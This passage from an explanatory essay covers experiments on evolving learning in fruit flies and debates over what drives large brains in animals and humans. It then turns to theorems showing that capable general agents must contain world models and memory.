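| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.55 | At both reliabilities |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.55 | Only at 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 | At neither |

In the middle row, the environment changes equally often for both learners, but selection favours learning in only one of them. Change between generations lowers f and so favours learning. Change within a lifetime lowers r, because what an animal learned when young may no longer be true, and so works against learning. The claim that change selects for learning is therefore too vague. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (2019) points out that even formal models use markedly different definitions of change.

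The table slightly understates the value of learning, because when an inherited preference is wrong, it is wrong for every animal that has it in that generation. If a wrong choice halves an animal's offspring, a preference that is right in 70% of generations gives a growth factor of about 0.81 per generation. Learners that are right equally often, but make their mistakes independently, have a growth factor of 0.85 before counting the drawbacks of learning.

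Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested the argument on fruit flies. They varied how reliable experience was and how fixed the best action was for 30 generations. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, reports that the combination of the two determined where learning evolved, as the theory predicts.

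### Breeding flies that learn

An earlier experiment used an environment where an inherited preference would be useless. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, describes how he and Tadeusz Kawecki offered fruit flies an orange jelly and a pineapple jelly to lay eggs on. For the first three hours, one jelly contained quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid. For the next six hours, neither did. The researchers bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the jelly that had never contained quinine. The right jelly was orange in odd generations and pineapple in even ones, so a fly could do well consistently only by remembering which jelly had been bitter.

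The experiment used eight such populations, each with 150 adults per generation, and eight control populations that never encountered quinine. At the start, the quinine did not affect where flies later laid their eggs. From about generation 15, the experimental flies consistently favoured the jelly that had not been bitter. Their preference without training did not change, so they had not simply evolved a liking for one fruit. They learned faster, showing a significant response after 45 minutes of training, whereas the control flies needed 135 to 225 minutes. They also remembered longer. Three hours after training they still avoided the jelly that had been bitter, while the control flies showed no effect after two hours. Mery estimated that by generation 23 their learning gave them a 15% fitness advantage in this environment, other things being equal.

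The improvement carried over to apple and tomato, which the flies had not encountered during selection, and to a test with sugar as a reward. This is real transfer, but to tasks closely related to the original. Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, a page from Dunlap's laboratory, reports that the group kept some of its own evolved populations to study questions such as how far learning generalises, but lost them when the laboratory closed during the pandemic.

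These flies could already learn before selection, since the control flies could also learn with enough training. Selection also improved an existing ability in parasitic wasps. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes four lines of wasps bred only from females that chose the colour they had been trained on. Learning improved within 10 generations.

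Learning may fail to evolve from nothing even in environments that favour it. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (2024), simulated animals spend part of their lives learning and the rest looking for food. In a population with random networks, learning brings no benefit at first, so the learning period can shrink to zero before selection can improve the networks' ability to learn. The researchers avoided this by fixing the period at 20 learning episodes for the first 10,000 generations while the networks evolved. When they then let the period evolve for another 50,000 generations, learning persisted in a wide range of environments.

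### What learning costs

The most obvious disadvantage of learning is that inexperienced animals perform poorly. Young birds often fail to find food, and bumblebees need practice before they can handle a new kind of flower.

The ability to learn can also harm a fly that never uses it. Mery put 10 eggs from a learning or control population in a vial with 10 eggs from a standard strain and counted the survivors. With 125 milligrams of yeast to eat, larvae from both kinds of population survived equally well, but with 50 or 25 milligrams, those from the learning populations did worse. Crossing separate learning populations did not remove the disadvantage, so inbreeding was not the cause. The larvae had plenty of food during the selection experiment, so this disadvantage probably had little influence on the outcome. Learning might evolve less readily in the wild, where larvae often crowd onto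 small patches of fruit.

Using the ability to learn can itself lower an animal's fitness. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained flies to avoid pineapple one day and orange the next, for 24 days on little food. From about day 12, trained flies from the learning populations laid fewer and fewer eggs compared with untrained flies from the same populations. The same treatment had no such effect on flies from the control populations, which suggests that quinine or stress was not responsible. The decline could be due to the energy that learning uses, or to old memories interfering with the flies' decisions about where to lay. In either case, learning is less beneficial in an environment that forces an animal to relearn too often.

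Learning also seems to trade off against lifespan. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies from long-lived populations were almost 40% worse at learning when young, and that flies that had evolved to learn better had shorter lives. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, suggests that trade-offs like these may be one reason wild flies haven't evolved to learn as well as they could.

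Despite these disadvantages, learning improved in an experiment where the same choice was always right. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, kept the right jelly the same in every generation and put quinine in the other one during training. A likely explanation for this unexpected result is that the flies' inherited preference was still far from ideal. If so, f in the inequality above should be how often the population's current preference is right, which may be much less often than the best possible preference would be. Learning would then help until selection produced an inherited preference strong enough to suffice without it.

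Learning also affected how the inherited preference evolved. Populations that had quinine to learn from evolved a stronger inherited preference than those without it when pineapple was the right choice, but a weaker one when orange was. Mery suggests that learning speeds up the evolution of a preference if it widens the differences in breeding success that selection acts on, and slows that evolution if it narrows them.

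### Prepared learning

Even animals that learn well do not learn everything equally easily. In the 1960s, the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues found that rats readily learned to avoid a sweet taste when illness followed it, but not when an electric shock to the feet did. The rats also struggled to associate illness with a light or a sound. The usual explanation, given in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* (Lotem and Halpern, 2025), is that in nature a taste is much more likely than a light or a sound to be connected with the cause of an illness. Psychologists call such a bias *prepared learning*.

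Dunlap and Stephens (2014) produced this type of bias in flies in the laboratory. The flies could use smell or colour to predict a bad taste, and the researchers varied the reliability of each cue separately. After 40 generations, flies learned more readily about whichever cue had been reliable for their population. Stephens's condition therefore applies to each cue separately, and an environment that selects for learning also selects for what the animal learns about.

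Researchers disagree about where these biases lie. Heyes, Chater and Dwyer, in *Sinking In*, argue that Garcia's findings have not held up, and that where animals do learn some fears more easily, the cause is what they pay attention to, not how they learn. The fly results are compatible with this, since flies that notice smells more would also learn more about them. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* argues that a general learning mechanism is compatible with biases suited to a species' way of life, because evolution can adjust the settings of one mechanism that many species share. If the bias is mostly in attention, an animal that seems unable to learn a task may only need the relevant information in a form it notices, but presenting the task differently will help much less if the bias is in the learning mechanism itself.

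## What produced general intelligence in animals?

The fruit flies that evolved to learn better were still only learning which food to avoid. Some animals cope with a much wider range of problems. Ravens live everywhere from arctic tundra to cities, and crows have learned to use cars to crack nuts. Biologists have several explanations for how such abilities evolved, which they test mostly by comparing brain sizes, because brain size is easier to measure than intelligence.

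### The rival explanations

| Explanation | What a large brain is for | Where brains should be larger |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive buffer | Changing behaviour when conditions change | Where the food supply varies more |
| Ecological intelligence | Finding food and getting at it | In species with demanding diets or habitats |
| Social brain | Cooperating with others, deceiving them and competing with them | In species with large groups or complex relationships |
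| Cultural intelligence | Learning skills from others | In species that learn socially and have long childhoods |

The explanations overlap, since an animal may learn from its mother how to find food in a bad winter. They are also all complicated by how much energy brain tissue uses. The *expensive brain framework* therefore predicts smaller brains where food regularly runs short. In a seasonal habitat, the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts the opposite.

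*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) combines several of these ideas in one model. A larger brain has greater drawbacks, but it stores more useful knowledge, which helps an animal survive or breed. An animal can acquire that knowledge alone or from others. According to *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026), heavy reliance on others evolves in the model only if animals copy accurately compared with how well they learn alone. In most simulated conditions, animals learned mainly by themselves, though they could still evolve large brains if their skills brought in enough extra food. Only a narrow range of conditions led to an ever-growing reliance on culture like that of humans.

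### Specialised mechanisms or general ones?

A larger brain could contain more specialised parts. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that the human mind is mostly a collection of mechanisms that each evolved to solve one recurring problem, such as choosing a mate or detecting cheats. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, quote their view that general mechanisms "achieve generality only at the price of broad ineptitude". They argue that an animal could do endlessly many things at any moment, and a purely general mechanism cannot tell which of them would help it survive. Cosmides and Tooby add that natural selection builds complex adaptations only to conditions that recur over many generations, which seems to rule out an adaptation for solving new problems.

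Chiappe and MacDonald agree that specialised mechanisms are best for stable problems, such as finding one's way through three-dimensional space, and that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have evolved. But they argue that motives narrow the search for solutions. A hungry child can cry, copy someone who has found food, or work out a plan, and it learns which of these worked when its hunger ends. Hunger recurs in every generation even if the way to satisfy it changes, so selection can favour a mechanism that finds new routes to an old goal.

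The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. To reach it, a raven had to pull up some string with its beak, hold it down with a foot, and repeat this several times. The separate movements may be innate, but the sequence was new. Some ravens managed it soon after first seeing the string, without gradual trial and error, while others never did. The experiment is good evidence that ravens can combine familiar movements to solve an unfamiliar problem. It is weaker evidence for a single general mechanism, which would also have to help with problems unrelated to string or food.

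Both sides allow for some general and some specialized mechanisms, but they disagree about how much of the mind each kind explains. Chiappe and MacDonald think general mechanisms became especially important in humans because the climate of the last two million years shifted quickly and unpredictably. They cite evidence that the largest increases in human brain size coincided with the largest climate swings.

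### Variable habitats

Sayol, Maspons and colleagues tested the cognitive buffer hypothesis on 1,217 species in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (2016). They measured brain volume by filling 4,744 museum skulls with lead shot, and used 15 years of satellite data to estimate how much plant growth varied across each species' range. Among birds that stay in one region year-round, those in more variable regions had larger brains for their body size.

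Environmental variation explained only about 4% of the variation in brain size overall, but 19% among woodpeckers and their relatives and 44% among owls. The overall figure is low partly because body size accounts for most of the variation in absolute brain size. Birds with broader diets also had larger brains, but diet did not account for the effect of the environment. None of three measures of social life was associated with brain size, though Sayol and colleagues accept that their measures may have missed what matters in bird societies.

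It is harder to tell whether variable habitats caused large brains to evolve. The family tree is consistent with brains growing after birds moved into seasonal regions. But Sayol and colleagues can't rule out that the birds that settled there already had large brains. In that case, variable habitats would have kept out small-brained species without making brains larger.

Pheasants, grouse and their relatives did not fit the pattern. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, examined 1,280 non-migratory species. In the coldest and most variable regions, they found that very large and very small brains were both more common than chance would predict, and medium-sized brains were almost absent. The small-brained birds there have large bodies, produce many young, and eat food such as buds, twigs and conifer needles,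 which is plentiful all winter but takes a large gut to digest. A grouse's food supply therefore stays fairly constant even though its habitat varies a great deal, so it has little need to keep finding new foods. Migrants also avoid the worst of the variation, and Sayol and colleagues found that birds that migrate further have smaller brains.

Frogs show the opposite of the main bird pattern. Luo, Zhong and colleagues (2017), in *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs*, compared 30 species from the mountains of south-western China and found smaller brains, relative to body size, where temperature varied more. Variation in rainfall and the length of the dry season had no clear effect. A gram of brain uses about as much energy in a cold-blooded animal as in a warm-blooded one, but the cold-blooded body as a whole uses less than a tenth as much. The brain therefore takes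 a larger share of a frog's energy, and a smaller brain may allow a longer hibernation. The evidence is modest, because the sample is small and the p-value was 0.048 in one analysis and 0.022 in another. It is plausible that variation makes flexible behaviour more valuable but also makes a large brain harder to feed, and that which effect is stronger depends on the animal.

### Solitary octopuses and sociable primates

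Octopuses are a difficult case for social and cultural explanations of intelligence. They use tools, solve problems, and have some of the largest brains of any invertebrate. Yet they mostly live alone, many cephalopods are cannibalistic, and parents often die after breeding once, so the young have little chance to learn from them.

Basava and colleagues compiled data on 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish from 3,933 papers to test preregistered predictions. After accounting for body size and relatedness, they found that species living on the seafloor had brains 0.58 standard deviations larger than those in open water (95% credible interval 0.08 to 1.07). Sociable species had brains an estimated 0.26 standard deviations smaller than solitary ones, though the interval included zero (−0.60 to 0.17 for the difference). The estimate was similar among squid and cuttlefish alone, so the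 large brains of solitary octopuses don't fully explain it.

Basava and colleagues do not treat these correlations as proof of cause. Of the 115 variables they looked for, only habitat, depth and sociality had complete data. The result supports explanations based on ecological demands more directly than the cognitive buffer hypothesis, because the seafloor is richer in food and more complex than open water, but not necessarily less predictable. Squid schools are also a poor test of ideas about the long-term relationships that primates have.

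Evidence from primates is mixed. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that diet was among the most consistent predictors of brain size in primates, with some support for sociality, while home range size mattered most in carnivores. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, found a role for both. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure brains, since the choice of measure tends to favor one hypothesis. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found that sociality correlates with absolute brain volume and the size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, while diet correlates with brain size relative to body size.

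### Modelling the human brain

The human brain tripled in size over about four million years. Correlations between species can't explain why, since this happened only once. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, instead built a model that predicts brain and body size in kilograms. In it, a female divides her energy at each age between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. The brain spends some of its energy on learning and remembering skills that bring in more energy. She uses these skills to get food alone, to get food with a partner, to compete with another individual, or to compete with a partner against another pair.

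González-Forero and Gardner tried every mix of these challenges and calculated what would evolve. The closest match to *Homo sapiens* came from a mix of 60% solitary ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. The predicted adult brain weighed 1.28 kilograms, compared with an observed average of 1.31.

Cooperation made brains smaller in the model, because individuals could rely on a partner's skills instead of using energy on a large brain. Competition between individuals could enlarge brains, but the bodies that went with them were too small. When competition was more common, clever rivals could make food so hard to get that growing a large brain was no longer worthwhile, and individuals bred early instead. Many versions of the social brain hypothesis, by contrast, assume that competition starts an arms race in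 intelligence.

In the model, brains also stayed smaller than human size if extra skill soon stopped improving a person's ability to get food. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could keep extra skill useful, because young people can go on learning from the skills others have accumulated. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, calls this link speculative, since the model contains no cultural dynamics. He adds that some predictions are sensitive to details such as how skill affects reproduction, and that the results have no clear bearing on intelligence in other species.

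González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, changed the interpretation with a later version of the model that followed evolution over time instead of calculating only its end point. Human-sized brains still evolved, but direct selection acted only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which sets fertility in the model. The brain grew because its size became genetically correlated with follicle numbers later in life. A challenging ecology, and apparently culture, created that correlation.

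This makes the large brain a by-product only in a narrow sense, because its skills still supply energy for growth and reproduction. The result also depends on the model's simplifying assumptions that everyone has the same chance of survival and that fertility is proportional to follicle numbers, which prevent brain size from affecting fitness directly.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, compared the model with fossils. The model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six *Homo* species, but its Neanderthals reach adult size too early, and its *Homo habilis* brain fluctuates between 400 and almost 1,000 grams as it develops. Because the proportions of each challenge were chosen to fit the adult sizes, and there is little independent evidence of how early humans spent their time, the match to those sizes supports the model less than it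 appears to.

Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, also questioned the usual assumption that brains grew because selection favored larger ones. University of Tübingen's *Larger Brain, Smaller Face* (2026) reports that directed selection may explain far less of the growth than researchers had thought. If so, an environment can produce large brains without directly rewarding them, much as Lenski's bacteria became specialists mainly by losing abilities they didn't use.

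### Why test scores and brain size are not enough

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a *general factor*, or g, a single score per person that captures as much as possible of what the tests have in common. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016) reviewed similar studies of animals and concluded that the results for rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence. They caution that researchers still need to validate that interpretation, particularly in primates.

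A general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose each test draws on a random half of 100 unrelated abilities, all equally important. Any two tests will share about 25 of the 50 abilities each uses, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. Health, boldness or an appetite for the reward could also raise an animal's scores on every test. A general factor describes differences between individuals, not the range of things they can do. If every member of a species were an equally good generalist, their scores would not vary and there would be no general factor.

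Brain size has some connection with flexible behaviour. Chiappe and MacDonald cite studies linking larger brain regions to innovation in primates and birds, including house sparrows that opened bus-station doors by triggering the sensors. But we can't tell from brain volume whether the extra tissue supports general learning or a specialised skill. Most of the studies above also use brain size relative to body size, which may be a poor measure. Basava and colleagues describe a comparison of mammals and birds in which performance on tests of self-control correlated with absolute brain size but only weakly with relative brain size.

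Burkart and colleagues favour the cultural explanation, in which young animals build their skills through contact with others. This may well be right for primates, but octopuses make it unlikely that learning from others is the only route to flexible intelligence.

### Observer selection

Even if biologists knew exactly how human intelligence evolved, they could not infer from our existence that it evolves easily, because anyone who asks whether it does must live on a planet where it evolved. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers.

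Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine the argument that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because blind evolution did. They compare two hypotheses. Under *Non-hard Intelligence*, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level minds, and such minds evolve on most planets with life. Under *Hard Intelligence*, there is no smooth path, and such minds evolve on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Under either hypothesis, every evolved civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors. Human evolution therefore shows that natural selection can produce human-level intelligence, but not that it usually does.

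How much we can still learn depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, observers should reason as if they were a random member of some group, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Our own intelligence then doesn't favour either hypothesis, because under both, every member of this group is certain to have intelligent ancestors. A trait that observers don't need can still be evidence of how easily it evolves. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding that bats on Earth echolocate makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

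Under the *self-indication assumption*, our existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If the hypotheses start out equally likely, Non-hard Intelligence becomes about 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence, which would outweigh almost any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation. The assumption also implies that we should be certain the world contains infinitely many observers like us, if we initially give that idea any nonzero probability.

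### What convergent evolution adds

Under the self-sampling assumption, the best evidence comes from intelligence outside our own ancestry. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Our lineage split from the crows' about 300 million years ago and from the elephants' about 100 million years ago. All four lineages evolved complex learning, memory and tool use, and our existence as observers did not depend on the other three doing so. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving a crow's or an elephant's abilities from a primitive nervous system was probably not extremely hard.

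The evidence doesn't show how likely the earliest and latest steps toward human-level intelligence were. All these animals inherited nervous systems that evolved only once, so that step could have been very unlikely. Their shared ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made intelligence easier to evolve later. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all depend on proteins that the common ancestor already had. No lineage other than ours has reached human-level intelligence, and octopus and crow brains may work in ways that can't be extended that far. Humans may also have prevented other lineages from reaching it by taking over the niche and driving their closest relatives extinct.

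The timing of evolution gives some further information. Define a *hard step* as one that would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which a planet is habitable. If intelligence needs n hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is therefore

(t / T)ⁿ

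Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce human-level intelligence and probably had about 1.1 billion habitable years left. If getting there required seven hard steps, meaning evolutionary steps that were each unlikely to happen in the time available, only about 21% of the planets that succeeded would do so as early as Earth did. With 20 hard steps, only about 1% would. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely.

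This reasoning can't rule out that the first nervous systems to evolve usually take over and block better designs. If they do, most planets could reach a dead end quickly, and the timing of evolutionary steps on successful planets would look no different. The model also implies that at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, but it doesn't limit how improbable that step could have been.

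## What must a learner contain to succeed at many tasks?

Comparing species shows which kinds of brain happened to evolve, but not which other kinds could have done the same job. Some computer scientists instead assume that an agent succeeds at a wide range of tasks, then prove what it must contain, whatever process produced it. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth) named such results in *Selection Theorems* (2021). Selection theorems describe the agents that natural selection, machine learning or a market would favour across a broad class of environments.

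The usual proposal is that a general agent must contain a *world model*, meaning enough internal information to predict what follows from an action in a given state. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that agents could do without an internal model, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep reacting to it.

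*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, proves much less than people think. People usually quote it as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. The theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its environment as orderly as possible must follow a deterministic rule. A rule that prescribes the same action in every state is deterministic, but it contains no information about the environment.

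### Goal depth and failure rate

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simple kind of environment. It has a finite number of states, and P is the fixed probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each to reach some state or take some action, either immediately or eventually. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The *goal depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent on any goal up to depth n. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves each of these goals at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would, so it achieves a goal at least 45% of the time if the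 best possible agent would achieve it half of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's training or architecture, or about whether it plans.

Anyone who can query such an agent with different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The table gives the largest possible error for three cases.

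| Goal depth n | P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 | P = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.021 |
| 201 | 0.053 | 0.158 | 0.010 |
| 2,001 | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.003 |

Making goals about four times as deep halves the error. The middle column describes a poor agent, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one. If it maintains that rate at a depth of 2,001, its choices still determine the probability to within 0.05. For rare events, however, the error can exceed the probability itself. At a depth of 51, an event with a probability of 0.01 can have an error of 0.02, so the agent may treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard.

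### What either-or goals reveal

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an experimenter wants to use only a robot's choices to estimate how often a sticky door opens when the robot pushes it. The robot's goal is to press a red or blue button and then push the door 25 times. It succeeds if it presses red and the door opens at most k times, or if it presses blue and the door opens more than k times. Because the robot must choose a button before its first push, the colour shows which outcome it treats as more likely. Each attempt to open the door takes two subgoals and the button press takes one, so the goal depth is 51.

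The experimenter repeats the question with k rising from 0 to 25. If the door really opens 60% of the time, the chance of at most 14 openings is 41%, and the chance of at most 15 is 58%. A perfect robot therefore presses blue up to k = 14 and switches to red at k = 15. The experimenter divides 15 by 25 to get an estimate of 0.6. A robot with a failure rate of 0.3 could switch at 14, 15 or 16, which gives an estimate between 0.56 and 0.64. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome estimates all of the environment's transition probabilities.

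Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. With goals of up to depth 50, the procedure's average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. It worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. This is good evidence that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour alone. It is no evidence that agents built without a model acquire one, because all the agents tested worked by learning an explicit model and planning with it.

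### Breadth without a horizon

An agent can perform perfectly on a huge number of goals without a world model if every goal ends after one action. Richens and colleagues prove this for agents that always choose the action most likely to reach any given set of states in the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not the probability that it will.

Suppose a robot presses the left switch whenever its goal is to turn on a light. This is the best choice if the left switch works 90% of the time and the right switch 80%, or if they work 9% and 8% of the time. It is also optimal if both switches work equally often. Any pattern of choices is optimal when nothing the robot does affects the outcome, so its choices don't rule out any value for any of the probabilities.

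Longer goals are different because the agent has to compare whole sequences of events, and which sequence is likelier depends on the sizes of the probabilities. The goals must also be varied, because an agent with only one long goal makes a single first choice, which its designer could have built in. The theorem therefore requires a range of long goals. A test suite could contain thousands of short tasks without requiring any model of how the world responds to actions.

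### Average performance and random choices

A guarantee that covers every goal is a lot to ask, since real agents do well on some goals and badly on others. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only low average *regret*, which is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible. Nayebi also allows agents that choose at random some of the time. Suppose an agent bets on one of two outcomes, the likelier of which has a probability of ½ + m. If the agent picks the other one with probability w, its regret, as a share of the best possible success rate, is

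regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

When the likelier outcome has a probability of 0.8, a regret of 0.03 means the agent picks wrongly 4% of the time. When the probability is 0.51, the same regret allows it to pick wrongly 76% of the time. An agent with low regret must therefore usually pick correctly when one outcome is much likelier, but it need not know which outcome is likelier when the probabilities are nearly equal.

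Relaxing the assumption weakens the conclusion. In the bound of Richens and colleagues, the error falls towards zero as goals get longer, for any failure rate below 1. Nayebi's bound on the average error has an extra term, proportional to average regret, that does not shrink as goals get longer. An agent that does well on average can still perform very badly in one part of the environment, and longer goals elsewhere don't fix that.

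*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the guarantee for every goal but also allows the agent to choose randomly. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always does at least half as well as the best possible agent. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 at a depth of 51 and 0.08 at 201, compared with 0.105 and 0.053 for agents that never randomise.

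Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Written as a list of permitted sequences, the goal "at most 12 openings in 25 pushes" has almost 17 million entries. Cifuentes instead has the robot bet on one of two sequences, a run of successes or a run of failures. If the robot bets on one success over one failure, P is at least 0.5. If it then bets on one failure over two successes in a row, P² is at most 1 − P, so P is at most 0.618. More bets of this kind narrow the range, and the error falls roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

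### Memory for what the agent cannot see

Real agents rarely see the whole state of the world. They may have to act on information they can no longer observe, as the fruit flies did when they had to recall which jelly had been bitter. Nayebi proves that agents in this position need memory.

A robot in front of a closed fridge must bet on whether there is milk inside. If it saw milk there this morning, the chance is 80%. If it saw someone take out a nearly empty carton, the chance is 20%. The closed door looks the same in both cases, so a robot whose memory doesn't distinguish these histories has to bet the same way after both, and its average regret over the two is at least 0.375. If a fifth of the cases in a test involve this confusion, they alone add at least 0.075 to its average regret. An agent with lower regret than that must distinguish the two histories.

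Cifuentes extends the original theorem to hidden states in a different way, but the result is less impressive than it first appears. The goals still refer to the true states, which the agent may be unable to see, so it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The agent only needs to know the odds and pick the better side in its first choice. After that, moving at random works as well as anything else because there is no time limit. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred to observations instead, and every state looked the same, a perfect agent would need no knowledge of the environment.

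In Nayebi's tests, the agent bets on what it will observe after a fixed series of actions. Simple bets show only whether it treats an observation as more or less likely than not. To recover the actual probability, the experimenter has to offer a choice between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with known odds, then vary the odds. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.15.

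An agent may also see its surroundings perfectly but not know which rules apply. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two environments require different actions in the same state, and any good agent must pass through that state, then a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between the two environments when it gets there. The researchers tested this in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether its target is at the end of the upper or the lower arm, but the "up" and "down" actions are swapped in half of the episodes. They trained each type of agent eight times.

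| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sees only its position and the goal | 0.19 |
| Also sees the last three steps | 0.88 |
| Recurrent network that remembers past positions | 0.75 |
| Recurrent network that remembers past positions and actions | 0.78 |
| No memory, but told whether the actions are swapped | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network, also told whether the actions are swapped | 0.78 |

Yamin and colleagues then tried to read the hidden rule from the agents' internal activity. They couldn't do this on the first visit to the fork, because nothing in the corridor indicates the rule. Once an agent with memory had tried one arm and come back, a simple classifier identified the rule 97% to 100% of the time. The classifier stayed at chance for the agent without memory.

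### Models of part of the world

None of these results requires an agent to know everything about its environment. Nayebi emphasises that an agent must represent only the distinctions that its tasks test. If the tasks fall into separate groups, an agent with low regret must keep in memory the distinctions that each group needs, which Nayebi calls *informational modularity*. This result concerns only what information memory preserves, so a single network without separate parts could satisfy it.

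The more common a group of tasks is, the more strongly it shapes memory. If tasks have margins like those in the fridge example and average regret is 0.003, memory can blur a necessary distinction in at most 1.6% of cases for a group that makes up half of the tests. For a group that makes up 1% of the tests, the limit is 80%, which barely constrains memory. Similarly, parasites face only weak selection to do well in hosts they seldom meet.

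Nayebi also concludes that if conditions switch between regimes that reverse the right answer, such as plenty and famine, the agent needs a lasting internal variable that tracks the regime. Nayebi compares this variable to a mood but does not claim that the agent feels anything. Another of Nayebi's conclusions is that two agents that succeed on the same tests and store no unnecessary distinctions must have the same memories except for the labels.

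*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) limits the world model to *affordances*, the actions that will probably achieve what the agent intends in its current state. Picking up a block is an affordance when a robot's gripper is beside it, but not when the gripper is across the room. The paper proves that an agent that is good at long sequences of such actions must contain an accurate model of their effects, but it need not model the effects of other actions, such as trying to grab a block that is out of reach.

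Partial models also reduce the computation needed for planning. If a solution takes five steps and an agent considers three promising actions at each step instead of all ten, it has 243 sequences to search instead of 100,000. But if the shortlist omits a necessary action, the agent never finds the solution.

Khetarpal and colleagues tried this with a language model that predicted what would happen to blocks on a simulated table. In the three-block task, a search over all actions found no reward within its budget of four simulations, while a search limited to affordances found one after an average of 2.75. With five blocks, the limited search earned an average reward of 1.56, compared with 0.79 for the full search. Each search was run only four times, and the experiment tested whether partial models are useful, not whether capable agents must have them.

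### From what succeeds to what training finds

An agent can contain a world model in the theorem's sense without being generally competent. The environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 25 attempts each, the proof needs roughly 50,000 either-or goals. Someone could write down the right first move for each goal in a table and add directions from every state to every other. The resulting agent would meet the theorem's conditions on those goals, and an experimenter could reconstruct the whole environment from its choices. But, like Chollet's chatbot with typed-in replies, it could not handle any goal missing from the table.

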